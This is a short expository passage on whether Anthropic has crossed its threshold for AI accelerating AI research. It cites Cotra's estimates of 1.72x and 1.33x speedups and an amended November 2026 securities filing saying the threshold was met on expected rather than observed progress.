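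The choice also matters for Anthropic's own threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. On the main estimate, AI and the compute bought in response would together make overall progress 1.72 times as fast. With compute held fixed and α at 0.55, AI's own contribution would make it only 1.33 times as fast. In an amended securities filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from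 current ones.
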